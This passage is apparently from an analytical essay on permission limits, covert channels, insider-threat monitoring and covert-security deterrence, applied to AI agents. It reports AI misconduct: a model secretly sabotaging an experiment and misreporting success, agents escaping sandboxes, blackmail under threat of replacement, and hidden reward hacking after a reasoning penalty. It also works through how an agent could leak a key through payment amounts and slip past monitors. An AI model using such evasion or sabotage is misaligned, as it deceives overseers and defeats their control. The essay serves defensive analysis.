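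An agent can therefore withhold effort or use bad judgement under any set of permissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly ruined the experiment in the simulated AI company by editing work it had permission to edit, so a monitor checking those permissions would have approved every step.

Harm can also come from a combination of permitted steps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists this among the features that distinguish attacks on agents from attacks on simple chatbots. A monitor can record earlier steps and block a sequence, such as sending a message after reading a private file, but only if someone has anticipated that sequence.

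### Leaks through side effects

Secrecy is harder to enforce than a spending limit. Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can't enforce the exact rule "reveal nothing about the secret", because whether a message reveals anything depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. Suppose an agent with access to medical records emails "hello" to an outsider. The outsider learns nothing if the agent sends that message every day, but learns a diagnosis if the agent sends it only when a certain patient is ill. The email is identical in both cases, so the monitor can't distinguish them. It can only enforce a cruder rule, such as no outgoing mail after reading a record, which also blocks harmless messages. Dongol's fence is a rule of this kind.

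*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) had already described many routes by which a secret can leak. In its example, a customer runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages isn't enough. The program could encode a few bits in the bill, which its owner has to see. It could open and close a file in a pattern, while a second program repeatedly tries to open the same file and notes when it can't. It could also vary how hard it works, so that another program on the same machine detects the change in speed. Lampson called routes of this last kind covert channels, meaning channels that nobody intended for communication.

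The payment agent can leak data through the amounts it pays, much as in Lampson's example of the bill. Suppose it has seen a 128-bit secret key, and one of the approved payees is an accomplice. There are 1,024 possible amounts from $0.01 to $10.24, so each payment can carry 10 bits, and thirteen payments can carry the whole key. The agent can make them all in one day, for an average total of about $67, and each is far below the $500 limit. The ceiling on financial loss still holds, but it doesn't prevent the agent from leaking the key.

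Lampson proposed that the customer, not the confined program, should determine everything that goes into such a channel. Here, the payment service could take each amount from an invoice that someone else had entered. The agent might still choose when to pay, which also carries information. Dongol found a timing leak even when the exact message had been approved, because an attacker who can time the agent's reply learns whether a secret matches the approved text.

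When closing a channel is impractical, the customer can limit how much information it carries instead. This may be enough to protect large secrets, but it doesn't protect short ones such as keys and passwords. At 10 bits a payment and 20 payments a day, a gigabyte of email would take more than 100,000 years to leak.

### When the enforcement point has a flaw

All these guarantees assume that the enforcement point works. According to Schneider, designers who want to enforce "no message after reading a file" have to identify every way the program can send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". In Claude Code, the harmless-looking ping command was one such way. The agent also must not be able to tamper with the enforcement point, so it can't have permission to edit the enforcement point's source code.

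A flaw does no harm until somebody finds it, so its importance depends on how good the party inside the system is at finding flaws. An obscure programming error in the payment service is nearly harmless when the only user is an ordinary clerk, but much more dangerous when the user is an agent that can search for weaknesses. Claude models have already exploited a software flaw on a real server to finish a task, and OpenAI's agents got out of supposedly isolated environments in July 2026. A company that replaces its agent with a more capable model may therefore weaken a guarantee without changing the code that enforces it.

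Mathematical proof can remove some flaws. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked formal verification of security properties ninth among the most important areas for work. Dongol's proofs take about 31,600 lines even for simplified agents. They apply to a real system only if it meets seven assumptions, including that the attacker can't see the agent's internal steps. A program that loads an outside image when it displays a reply could break that assumption without anyone noticing.

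Simple limits are easier to implement correctly. The payment limit needs little more than a counter, a maximum and a list of payees, and engineers can test these very thoroughly. FIDES needs correct labels on all its data and correct software around every tool that supplies the data, so a skilled agent has many more places to look for a mistake.

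## Can monitoring catch a party that rarely defects?

Permission checks can't stop a party from misusing access it legitimately has, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when it sabotaged the experiment. Catching this kind of misuse takes monitoring, in which a person or program examines records of what the party did and raises an alarm if something looks suspicious. The monitor will sometimes be wrong because it has to use judgement, whereas enforcing a payment limit only takes counting.

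Monitoring has caught real insiders. But when defections are rare, even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms, and one tuned to avoid false alarms tends to miss many defections.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an organization records a million work sessions, and one in 10,000 contains a defection. A monitor that catches 99% of these 100 defections raises 99 correct alarms. If it also flags 1% of the innocent sessions, it raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 is real.

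The table shows how this changes with the false-alarm rate, if an analyst can review 25 alarms a day.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Working days to review all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% | 404 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% | 44 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% | 8 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% | 4 |

Catching more of the defections would barely change these shares. If a monitor caught all 100 but also flagged 1% of innocent sessions, still only about 1 in 100 alarms would be real, because innocent sessions outnumber defecting ones by 9,999 to 1.

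People often overlook this when they judge a test by its accuracy alone, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the point to computer security, using a hypothetical small office whose computers log 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the office would get 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be real. Several detectors with published test results had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, although the best came close to the target.

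The number of false alarms staff will tolerate is less certain. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff and relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. These studies suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. By that standard, even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% is too high in the example above.

Large organizations have a harder problem because they have far more events to check. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), which describes Google's system for detecting insider threats, points out that a 0.1% false-alarm rate on 10 million events a day produces 10,000 false alerts a day. The paper sets a limit of ten investigations a day for Google's system.

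### Comparing a party with its own past

Some monitors look for patterns described in advance, such as the traces of a known attack program. They work poorly against an insider who uses ordinary tools and valid permissions. Anomaly detection instead learns what is normal for a particular user or machine and flags departures from it. Axelsson notes that it could detect abuses of legitimate access that are hard to define in a policy.

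Beadles and Cain (2026), in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, show how such a system can work. They split each user's logs into windows of a day or more and count the logons, emails, file accesses and other actions in each part of a window. They then train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each window into a short summary and rebuilds the window from it. The network rebuilds familiar patterns more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so a large rebuilding error suggests unusual behaviour.

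Most of a typical time window contains no activity, because people don't use their computers for much of the day. A standard autoencoder therefore mainly learns to predict inactivity. Beadles and Cain's autoencoder reconstructed whether anything happened separately from how much happened. Short attacks showed up mainly in whether anything happened, while longer ones also changed the amount.

Their experiment used information that an employer would not have. The data included the date of every attack, so they could train the network on each attacker's normal periods and leave out a week on either side of the attack. They also chose the weights for the two errors by checking which worked best on the test data. This was reasonable for their aim of studying how the signal behaves, but an employer doesn't know when an employee turned, or whether one did, so the "normal" history may already contain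 the misuse.

An AI agent can build up a long history in days. But when a company replaces the agent's model, that history describes the old model, and the new one may behave differently for innocent reasons.

### Results on invented employees

Real logs of insiders at work are confidential, so most researchers test detectors on synthetic data from CERT. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer (2013) describe how they generated it. Their software gives each imaginary employee a job, friends, interests and a level of job satisfaction, and produces the logs such a person might leave. They then insert attacks written with the help of counterintelligence experts. In one attack, an employee whose colleagues have lost their jobs becomes less punctual and uploads company documents to Dropbox.

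One version of the data covers 1,000 employees and 32.8 million activities, according to *Insight-LLM* (2025). Only 7,316 of the activities are abnormal, about one in 4,500, but they belong to 70 employees, or 7% of the workforce.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports cutting false alarms from about 80 a day to about six on a selection from the CERT data. The most precise version of its detector was right in 22.5% of the cases it flagged, where a case is one user's activity on one day. About 1.3% of the cases in the test were malicious. If the detector worked equally well where only one case in 10,000 was malicious, it would be right about once in 440 alarms. Another detector in the same tests raised fewer than one false alarm every two days but found almost none of the attacks.

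The paper also wrongly calls CERT a real company dataset, which makes these results look more general than they are. In *Chimera* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), five security experts rated samples of CERT an average of 1.78 out of 5 for realism. CERT's emails contain text on unrelated subjects, such as the plot of a ballet. Yu and colleagues built an alternative dataset by having AI agents play the staff of small companies, and the experts rated it 4.20.

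They then tested four detectors on both datasets, using the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The detectors scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on CERT but only 0.69 to 0.82 on the new data. When the researchers trained the detectors on CERT and tested them on the new data, three of the four flagged every record. Those three were right 30% of the time because 30% of the test records were malicious. No real company has a proportion near that, so even the scores on the more realistic data are a poor guide to how many false alarms an employer would get.

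Glasser and Lindauer had warned against expecting too much from their data. It can show that a detector finds the employees who use USB drives most often, but not that those employees are more likely to be malicious, because the people who generated the data decided how malicious employees behave. Kantchelian and colleagues add that the innocent employees in CERT are too predictable, so detectors probably raise fewer false alarms on them than they would on real staff.

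### Fifteen volunteers at Google

Google has used Facade since 2018 and tested it on its workforce of more than 100,000. Fifteen employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, such as plans for an unreleased device. The researchers then checked whether Facade could pick them out from everyone else at the company.

Facade estimates how likely an employee with a given role and set of colleagues is to open a given document, based on who has opened it before, rather than mainly comparing employees with their own past. The researchers trained it without examples of attacks by pairing real accesses with the wrong employees and teaching it to distinguish these false pairs from the real ones. Opening a rarely opened document looks suspicious only if that employee is unlikely to open it.

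With ten investigations a day, Facade would have found three or four of the fifteen volunteers. Its reported false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, which here means that analysts investigate fewer than one employee in 10,000 each day. Ten a day for two weeks is 140 investigations, and at least 97% of them would have been of people who weren't taking part.

This is still a good result. Other ways of combining the same scores needed far more investigations to find as many volunteers. The company also needs to notice only one suspicious access to start an inquiry that can uncover the rest. In its first weeks of use, Facade found several real, previously unsuspected cases. But it missed at least eleven of fifteen people who were doing what it was designed to detect, and the trial assumed that analysts would recognize every attacker they investigated.

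Facade does not cover AI agents, which have no meetings or managers to infer their roles from. Adapting it would take more than finding substitutes for that data. To reduce false alarms, Facade ignores an unusual access if several people with similar colleagues made similar ones at about the same time, since they probably shared a business reason. That makes sense for employees, who seldom defect at the same time, but copies of one model may well do so, and the same pattern among them could be a warning.

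### Misuse that looks like work

Kantchelian and colleagues state that Facade can't detect malicious actions that are indistinguishable from an employee's everyday work. An engineer who steals the designs she works on opens the same files as an honest engineer, so Google relies on other defences against such theft.

Small amounts of misuse can also be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Suppose each clerk in an office opens 25 records a day on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the monitor raises an alarm above 40. If the daily counts follow a bell curve, an honest clerk exceeds the limit on about 0.13% of days. An office with 1,000 honest clerks and 250 working days a year would have about 340 false alarms a year. A clerk who opens three extra records a day to sell them would exceed the limit about twice a year.

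Adding up her activity over a longer period helps. Three extra records a day come to 750 a year, nine times the random variation expected in a yearly total. The monitor would almost certainly detect that if the amount of honest work stayed constant, but workloads change, and a clerk whose department gets 12% busier will show the same increase. To find the cause, somebody has to compare the records the clerk opened with the cases she was handling.

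A monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behavior can miss misuse that grows slowly, and so can a zero trust system. A monitor that never updates its baseline raises an alarm whenever someone's duties change. Comparing people with their colleagues avoids some of these problems, because one person's habits don't change the group's average much, but it doesn't help if misuse is already common in the group. Facade did worse than chance after Kantchelian and colleagues added 256 copies of the simulated attacks to its training data.

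### What a clean record proves

An organization that has watched a party for a long time without an alarm may decide to trust it more, though the party might still defect on rare occasions. Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect, and they use a simple rule to calculate how large the risk could still be.

If a party defects with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, the chance that n trials are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

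p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

*Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug regulators require it in some cases, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The exact upper bound on the defection rate is 14% after 20 clean trials, 1.5% after 200 and 0.3% after 1,000. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

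Lynch and colleagues found no covert sabotage by ten models in 200 runs, but the 1.5% bound applies only to the group as a whole. Each model had 20 runs, so any one of them could have a true rate of up to 14%.

The bound also assumes that the monitor would catch every defection. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly side effects were looked for before drawing conclusions from a report of none. If a monitor catches only a quarter of defections, roughly Facade's success rate with the volunteers, the bound becomes four times as high. A thousand sessions without an alarm are then compatible with a defection rate as high as 1.2%, rather than 0.3%.

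The bound's most important assumption is that the party will behave in the future as it did in the trials. That is reasonable for a drug, because its side effects don't depend on whether a trial is under way. The assumption fails for a party that chooses when to defect. Suppose an agent has made 1,000 payments without a defection, 990 of them for $10 and ten for $10,000. The bound on its defection rate is 0.3% overall but 26% for the $10,000 payments, because the record contains only ten of them. The record gives no bound for a $1 million payment if the agent has never handled one.

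Testers can partly address this problem by including more situations where defecting would benefit the party. They can't easily deal with a party that recognizes tests and behaves differently in them, as some AI models may. In that case, running more tests lowers the bound on the party's defection rate in tests, but testers learn nothing about its behaviour in real use.

### In time, or afterwards?

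A monitor that examines an action before it takes effect can prevent harm, while one that reads the logs later can only limit further harm, help repair the damage and perhaps discourage others. Facade is mostly the second kind. It processes logs in batches and ranks employees on their activity over the previous seven days, so by the time an analyst opens the case, the employee has already seen the documents.

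How much the delay matters depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. A company can restore an altered file from a backup, reverse a change to its software and sometimes recover a payment if it acts quickly. It can't take back a design that a competitor has already seen. Replacing a stolen access key stops the thief from using it again but doesn't bring back the data already taken. The company also can't undo an injury or the destruction of the only copy of something. Some harms are reversible at first but become permanent, as when people discover a falsified safety test only after the product is in use.

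If the monitor checked everything in advance, each false alarm would interrupt somebody's work. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the organization with a million sessions would interrupt 9,999 innocent ones. But suppose only 5,000 of the sessions include an irreversible action. If the monitor pauses only the sessions it flags among those 5,000, it interrupts about 50 innocent ones and leaves the rest for later review.

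Monitoring those 5,000 sessions is also more efficient against a party that chooses when to defect. If all 100 defections fall within them, two-thirds of the alarms there will be real, compared with one in 100 for the same monitor before.

For some tasks, pausing isn't practical. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Learning-Based Mitigation of Insider Threats*, give the example of a driver who slows down to let another car merge, then speeds up to cause a collision and claim the insurance. They argue that the defender has to work out the hidden aim and counteract it at the same time, because correcting it afterwards is too late. In simulations, their method does this by estimating the attacker's strategy from its movements and continuously adjusting the response. It assumes the defender already knows the mathematical form of that strategy, which is plausible for a car changing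 speed but much less so for an employee with access to thousands of files.

### Records the party cannot write

Monitoring can catch a defection only if the records it uses contain evidence of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's report of success left out its change to the experiment and the diagnostic measurements that were consistent with sabotage. A monitor that read only that report would have seen a normal, successful run.

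The record therefore has to come from a component that the monitored party can't influence, such as the gateway in front of a database or the service that makes payments. That component should write each entry when the action happens. The party shouldn't be able to change or delete entries, or switch off the recording.

In Yu and colleagues' simulated companies, logging runs at a higher level than the agents, in "append-only mode", so new entries can be added but the agents playing employees can't alter old ones. Append-only storage would not be enough if the agents wrote the entries themselves, because it would preserve false entries too.

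This protection is also an assumption. In their threat model, Yu and colleagues fully trust the logging system and the computers it runs on. In a real company, somebody administers those computers and could interfere with the records. The company can reduce this risk by sending a copy of each entry straight to a separate system with different administrators. Removing an entry without leaving a mismatch between the two copies would then require an administrator from each system.

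## Can the risk of being caught keep a party honest?

Records that a party can't alter make it easier to catch that party cheating. They may also deter cheating, if the party knows about them and has something to lose. Aumann and Lindell formalized this idea with a covert adversary, which may deviate from a protocol in any way but would rather not be caught. They think this describes many companies and governments that can't risk the embarrassment, as well as candidates for president of a country club.

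A protocol can guarantee a certain probability of catching a cheater, but it cannot guarantee that the cheater will care about being caught. Deterrence therefore works well on some parties and not at all on others, and there are good reasons to doubt that it works reliably on AI agents.

### A party that cheats 1% of the time

A protocol cannot guarantee that it will catch every cheating party with a fixed probability, such as one half. Aumann and Lindell give the example of a party that cheats in only 1% of runs, which leaves nothing to catch in the other 99%.

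The required probability of detection depends on how likely the cheating is to succeed. If a party's strategy succeeds in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × p, where ε is the deterrence factor. With ε = 1/2, a party that cheats successfully in 1% of runs must be caught in at least 0.5% of all runs.

Aumann and Lindell also considered and rejected a definition that protects only against parties whose messages look honest. Suppose a protocol tells a party to toss a fair coin, and the party reports 1 twice as often as 0. The bias is obvious over many runs, but a single report of 1 doesn't show that the party cheated. The definition would also offer no protection against a party that accepted a one-in-a-million risk of being caught, even if that party learned everyone's secrets every time.

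Their final definitions cover every possible party, including a malicious one that doesn't care about being caught, so the guarantee of detection holds whatever the party's motives. Those motives affect only whether the risk of detection deters the party.

### Three definitions of covert security

To define cheating, cryptographers imagine an incorruptible go-between who collects everyone's inputs, computes the result and hands it back. A party cheats successfully if it achieves something in the real protocol that would be impossible with the go-between, such as learning another party's input. Cryptographers prove a protocol secure by showing that a "simulator" dealing only with the go-between could reproduce the outcome of any attack on the real protocol, which means the attack gains nothing extra.

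Aumann and Lindell's weakest definition, called failed simulation, lets the simulator fail sometimes, because a failure corresponds to successful cheating. In return, the protocol must expose the cheater often enough:

Pr[all honest parties name the cheater] ≥ ε × |Pr[D(ideal) = 1] − Pr[D(real) = 1]| − μ(n)

Here D is any efficient test that takes the outcome of a run and outputs 1 or 0. The difference between the two probabilities measures how well D distinguishes the real protocol from the ideal one, and so how much the cheater has achieved. The last term, μ(n), is an error that becomes negligible as the security parameter n, roughly the key length, increases.

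Under this definition, whether a party cheats can still depend on other parties' secrets. A company might look honest when its partner's data are worthless and cheat when the data are valuable enough to justify the risk.

The explicit-cheat definition prevents this by adding a "cheat" instruction to the imaginary world. A party that sends it receives all the honest parties' inputs. With probability ε, the go-between tells the honest parties who cheated. Otherwise it tells them nothing and lets the cheater choose the honest parties' results. The cheater has to send the instruction before learning anything, so the decision to cheat can't depend on the honest parties' inputs.

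Under the strong explicit-cheat definition, the go-between hands over the inputs only if the cheating goes undetected. Aumann and Lindell illustrate the difference with bank robbery, which is more tempting if robbers who are caught can keep the money. When ε = 1, a party that cheats is certain to be caught, but it may still learn the secrets under the explicit-cheat definition. Under the strong definition it learns nothing, and the guarantee is the same as security against malicious parties.

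A protocol that is secure against malicious parties meets all three definitions for any ε, because no party can cheat successfully. A protocol that meets any of them with a non-negligible ε is also secure against semi-honest parties. Covert security therefore lies between semi-honest and malicious security. If ε = 0, the definitions require nothing.

The original model also fixes the set of corrupted parties before the protocol starts, so it poorly fits a party that becomes dishonest halfway through. Nargis and Hasan's *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model* extends the definition to parties that an adversary can corrupt at any time, even after the protocol has finished. In the more realistic version of such models, the adversary then learns the party's full history, because nobody can verify that the party erased its old data.

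### No honest party may be accused

Covert security also requires that the protocol never identify an honest party as a cheater, except with negligible probability. Without this rule, which Aumann and Lindell call detection accuracy, a party caught cheating could blame a fault in the protocol. All the honest parties must also identify the same cheater, because they can't act against anyone if they disagree. A workplace monitor, by contrast, usually produces only a suspicion that somebody has to investigate.

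"Honest" here means following the protocol. If a software bug makes a company send a wrong message, the other parties may correctly report a deviation that nobody intended, but their report doesn't distinguish a defection from an error. A contract that heavily penalizes every deviation would therefore also punish companies with bad software.

### Open all the circuits but one

In Yao's protocol, the recipient can't see which function the sender's garbled circuit computes. Aumann and Lindell's remedy is for the sender to supply several circuits and for the recipient to inspect all but one. With two circuits, the main steps are:

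1. The recipient gets the keys for her own input through oblivious transfer. For each bit of her input, the sender offers two keys, and she receives the one that matches her bit without the sender learning which one she took.
2. The sender builds two garbled circuits and sends both. It also sends commitments to the keys for its own input, which work like sealed envelopes whose contents it can't change later.
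3. The recipient picks one circuit at random, and the sender reveals all the keys to it.
4. The recipient unscrambles that circuit and checks that it computes the agreed function and that its keys match the ones she already has. If not, she announces that the sender cheated.
5. If the circuit passes, the sender reveals the keys that represent its own input in the other circuit, and the recipient runs that one.

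Opening the first circuit gives away no secrets, because the sender hasn't yet revealed which keys stand for its input.

The recipient opens all but one of the circuits, so a sender who makes one false escapes only if that one stays unopened. With two circuits, the chance of catching the sender is ε = 1/2. With ten it is 9/10, and with ℓ it is 1 − 1/ℓ. Making two circuits false doesn't help the sender, because the recipient is sure to open at least one of them.

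In theory, a sender could build a circuit with two sets of keys, one that unlocks the agreed function and another that unlocks a different function, then hand over the first set for inspection and use the second for the real computation. Fixing the keys before the inspection prevents this.

The sender can also attack through the keys. Suppose it offers a valid key for an input bit of 1 and a broken key for 0. If the recipient's bit is 1, everything works normally. If it is 0, she catches the sender, but her complaint reveals her bit to the sender.

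To stop this, the recipient splits each bit into several random bits, called shares, whose sum is odd if the real bit is 1 and even if it is 0. One broken key then reveals nothing about the real bit. To learn anything the sender has to tamper with the keys for every share, and is then very likely to be caught. In the 2010 version of the protocol, ℓ circuits and m shares per bit give

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)).

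Three circuits and three shares give exactly 1/2, and ten of each give about 0.9. The failed-simulation definition allows the attack through the keys, so two circuits give 1/2 without any splitting.

A sender could also stop responding when the recipient asks to open the false circuit. If stopping didn't count as cheating, the sender would succeed half the time and never be caught. The basic definition therefore allows the protocol to treat a party that stops as a cheater. This could punish a party whose computer has crashed, but Aumann and Lindell reply that parties can save each step to disk and resume after a restart. They would find a crash that destroyed the disk at the critical moment "highly suspicious". They also describe a version that doesn't punish crashes, in which the sender can't tell which circuit the recipient is opening. This version needs a stronger but less efficient form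 of oblivious transfer.

### What covert security costs

The failed-simulation version with ε = 1/2 takes twice the computing work and twice the bandwidth of Yao's protocol for semi-honest parties. The strong version takes more of both, because the recipient needs an oblivious transfer for every share. In 2007 the number of shares grew with the security parameter, but by 2010 three shares per bit were enough for ε = 1/2.

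Protocols secure against malicious parties were much less efficient at that time. In one of the best, the amount of data grew in proportion to a security setting that had to be at least 680, though researchers conjectured that 160 might be enough. In the covert protocol, the data grows with the number of circuits, which can be as low as three.

This advantage disappears if the designer wants near-certain detection. With n circuits, a cheating party escapes detection with probability 1/n, so a detection probability of ε = 99% takes 100 circuits and ε = 99.9% takes 1,000. Covert security is more efficient only when a moderate chance of being caught is enough to deter the party.

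### How large must the risk be?

Suppose the party gains G if it cheats successfully, loses L if it is caught, and gets zero if it stays honest. Suppose also that it is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average result.

Under the strong definition, a party that is caught forfeits the gain. Cheating is then worth (1 − ε)G − εL on average. This is negative, and the party refrains, if

ε > G / (G + L).

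A party that keeps the gain even when caught receives G for certain and pays L with probability ε. It refrains if

ε > G / L.

With G = 1 and L = 4, the risk of being caught has to exceed 20% to deter cheating if the party forfeits the gain when caught, and 25% if it keeps it. The table shows what happens as the penalty falls. Its last column gives the smallest number of circuits that would deter a party that forfeits its gain, ignoring the small correction for shares.

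| Penalty L, with G = 1 | Risk needed if the gain is forfeited | Risk needed if the gain is kept | Circuits needed if the gain is forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | over 20% | over 25% | 2 |
| 1 | over 50% | impossible | 3 |
| 0.25 | over 80% | impossible | 6 |
| 0 | impossible | impossible | no number is enough |

Without a penalty, even certain detection doesn't deter cheating. If a party forfeits its gain when caught, it is no worse off than before it cheated, so it has no reason to prefer honesty, and if it keeps the gain, it is better off cheating every time.

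The gain from cheating usually varies more than the penalty. If the chance of being caught is ε = 1/2 and the penalty is L = 4, a party that forfeits its gain when caught won't cheat for a gain of less than 4. It may behave honestly hundreds of times when the gain is small, then cheat the first time the gain is 5. A fixed penalty can therefore deter all but the most harmful defections. To prevent this, the designer has to make the penalty and the chance of being caught high enough to deter cheating for the largest gain the party will encounter, or cap the gain with a limit the party can't change.

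Detection is more effective against habitual cheating than against one-time cheating. If each attempt carries a 20% risk of being caught, a party has only about an 11% chance of getting away with ten. But a party that plans to cheat once and leave faces only a 20% risk.

In covert security, ε is the minimum chance of being caught, however a party cheats. Few workplaces have a number like that. Facade's success rate of about a quarter at Google is an average, and a careful insider might run a much smaller risk. An employee who has read a secret plan can't be made to forget it, so they keep the gain even if caught. Even if the risk were 25% for everyone, the penalty would have to be more than four times what the employee expected to gain to deter them.

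### Making the penalty larger

In the basic covert protocol, a recipient who finds a false circuit knows that the sender cheated but can't prove it to a judge. The sender can deny it and may lose only that recipient's business. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (Schwartzbach, 2021) credits Asharov and Orlandi with the remedy, called publicly verifiable covert security. An honest party that detects cheating also gets a certificate that anyone can check.

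The certificate reveals nothing about the honest party's input, and a dishonest party can't forge one to frame someone else. Asharov and Orlandi's protocol is almost as efficient as Aumann and Lindell's. Asharov and Orlandi expect public humiliation or legal action to deter cheating far more than one partner's private knowledge of it, so a smaller ε is enough. By the inequalities, if publicity raises the penalty from 4 times the gain to 99 times, the risk needed to deter a party that forfeits its gain if caught falls from 20% to 1%.

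Certificates also make automatic fines possible. In the arrangement Schwartzbach analyses, each party pays a deposit at the start and gets it back unless the evidence shows that it cheated. A program on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single party controls, can hold the money and check the evidence.

The deposit has to grow as detection becomes less likely. Suppose a cheater gains $1,000 and keeps it even if caught, which happens with probability ε. If the designer wants cheating to be at least $200 worse than honesty on average, the deposit must be at least ($1,000 + $200)/ε. This is $2,400 if ε = 1/2 and $12,000 if ε = 1/10. Schwartzbach proves a similar general result, in which each party's payment grows with the safety margin divided by ε.

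Large deposits exclude honest parties that don't have the money. They also work only if the parties are risk-neutral and, as Schwartzbach puts it, "everything has a price". An employee who wants revenge may take it however large the fine. The managers of the Northern Bank, whose families had been kidnapped, would have opened the vault whatever deposit they stood to lose.

Schwartzbach also shows that payments can create any desired set of incentives only if the evidence reveals essentially everything that happened. If two actions leave the same evidence, as when a nurse opens a record either to treat the patient or to sell the information, any fine must be the same for both.

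### Punishing the wrong party

Outside cryptography, the evidence may point to an innocent party, which weakens deterrence as well as being unfair. Suppose an honest party has a probability φ of being punished anyway. Honesty then costs φL on average, so a party that keeps its gain refrains from cheating only if

ε − φ > G / L.

Suppose a party gains G = 1 by cheating, loses L = 4 if punished, and has a φ = 10% chance of being punished even when honest. To deter cheating, the risk of punishment for a cheater then has to exceed 35%, instead of the 25% that would apply if honest parties were never punished. If the guilty and the innocent are equally likely to be punished, no penalty deters anyone, because staying honest doesn't lower the risk of punishment, and a harsher penalty would only do more harm to the innocent.

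When employees share an account, a company may detect a theft without being able to tell who committed it. Suppose ten employees use one login and the company detects every theft from it. If it punishes one of the ten at random, a thief has only a 10% chance of being punished. If it punishes all ten, the first theft becomes very risky, but an employee who expects a colleague to steal also expects to be punished either way, and so may as well steal too.

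*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes a similar effect in a mathematical model of cyberattacks, where a defender has to guess who was responsible. When one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then have less fear of retaliation, so they become more aggressive too. Better detection can even weaken deterrence if the additional attacks it reveals are hard to trace.

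Separate logins for AI agents therefore also strengthen deterrence. An employee who shares a login with an agent could be punished for something the agent did, or could blame the agent for a deliberate theft. Separate logins raise ε for the guilty party and lower φ for the other, even if no one detects more thefts.

### Can an AI agent be deterred?

Deterrence assumes that a party that cheats will still be there to suffer the penalty. An embezzler is still the same person when tried a year later, but an AI agent may exist only for one task, and the next copy of the model may remember nothing about it. The company can delete the copy that misbehaved, but that copy had already finished its work. Retraining the model affects future versions, which the current one may or may not have any reason to care about. Schwartzbach mentions a similar difficulty with punishing anonymous people on the internet.

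The agent also needs something to lose, because if L = 0, no level of monitoring will deter it. Replacement isn't a dependable penalty. The threat of it provoked blackmail in Anthropic's 2025 simulations, so it could give an agent a reason to cheat instead of deterring it.

Penalizing the organization behind the agent is more promising. If a supplier's purchasing agent cheats, the supplier can lose a deposit, a contract or a court case. The supplier has a lasting identity and assets, so the inequalities apply to it in the usual way. The penalty gives the supplier a reason to choose a better model, test it and restrict what it can do, though it doesn't deter the agent itself. It works less well if the supplier doesn't know how to prevent the agent from cheating.

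Finally, the party has to believe it is likely to be caught. The inequalities describe its decision only if ε is the risk as the party sees it. Robert Hanssen was confident he could get away with spying, so any monitoring he didn't know about would not have deterred him.

AI models sometimes consider the risk of detection. In an example from Apollo Research, a model was told not to use code for its intermediate calculations. In its reasoning, the model first suggested that nobody could know if it did. It then noted that its overseers could see any code it ran, and decided it had better follow the instruction. In another example, a model given an impossible coding task considered whether hidden tests might run after it submitted its answer and whether they would catch what it had done.

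These examples show that a belief about monitoring can enter a model's reasoning, but not how often such a belief changes what the model does. They are also only partly reassuring, since a model's obedience is no reason to expect it to obey when it thinks nobody will see, if it obeys because it expects to be seen.

An agent's beliefs about monitoring may also be easy to change. An employee learns from experience which rules the company enforces, but an agent may rely mainly on the text in front of it. A stranger could send the agent an email saying that monitoring is off for maintenance, which would lower its estimate of ε even though the monitor hadn't changed. An agent can also form mistaken beliefs on its own. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated when they were real, and the threat of punishment for real attacks can't deter an agent that believes this.

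### Google's accidental penalty

Developers can also apply penalties during training in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A penalty lowers the score, which can change later behaviour even if the model never anticipates the penalty, but the change may not be the one the developers wanted.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended, such as by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

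Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, so the model was probably taking more shortcuts even though its reasoning mentioned them much less.

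The following rough estimates assume that the solution features are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, about 11 were silent and 89 were mentioned. By the end there were 126, about 46 silent and 80 mentioned. Silent shortcuts had roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones had fallen by only about a tenth. The terms themselves fell much further, perhaps because the model discussed each shortcut more briefly or in different words.

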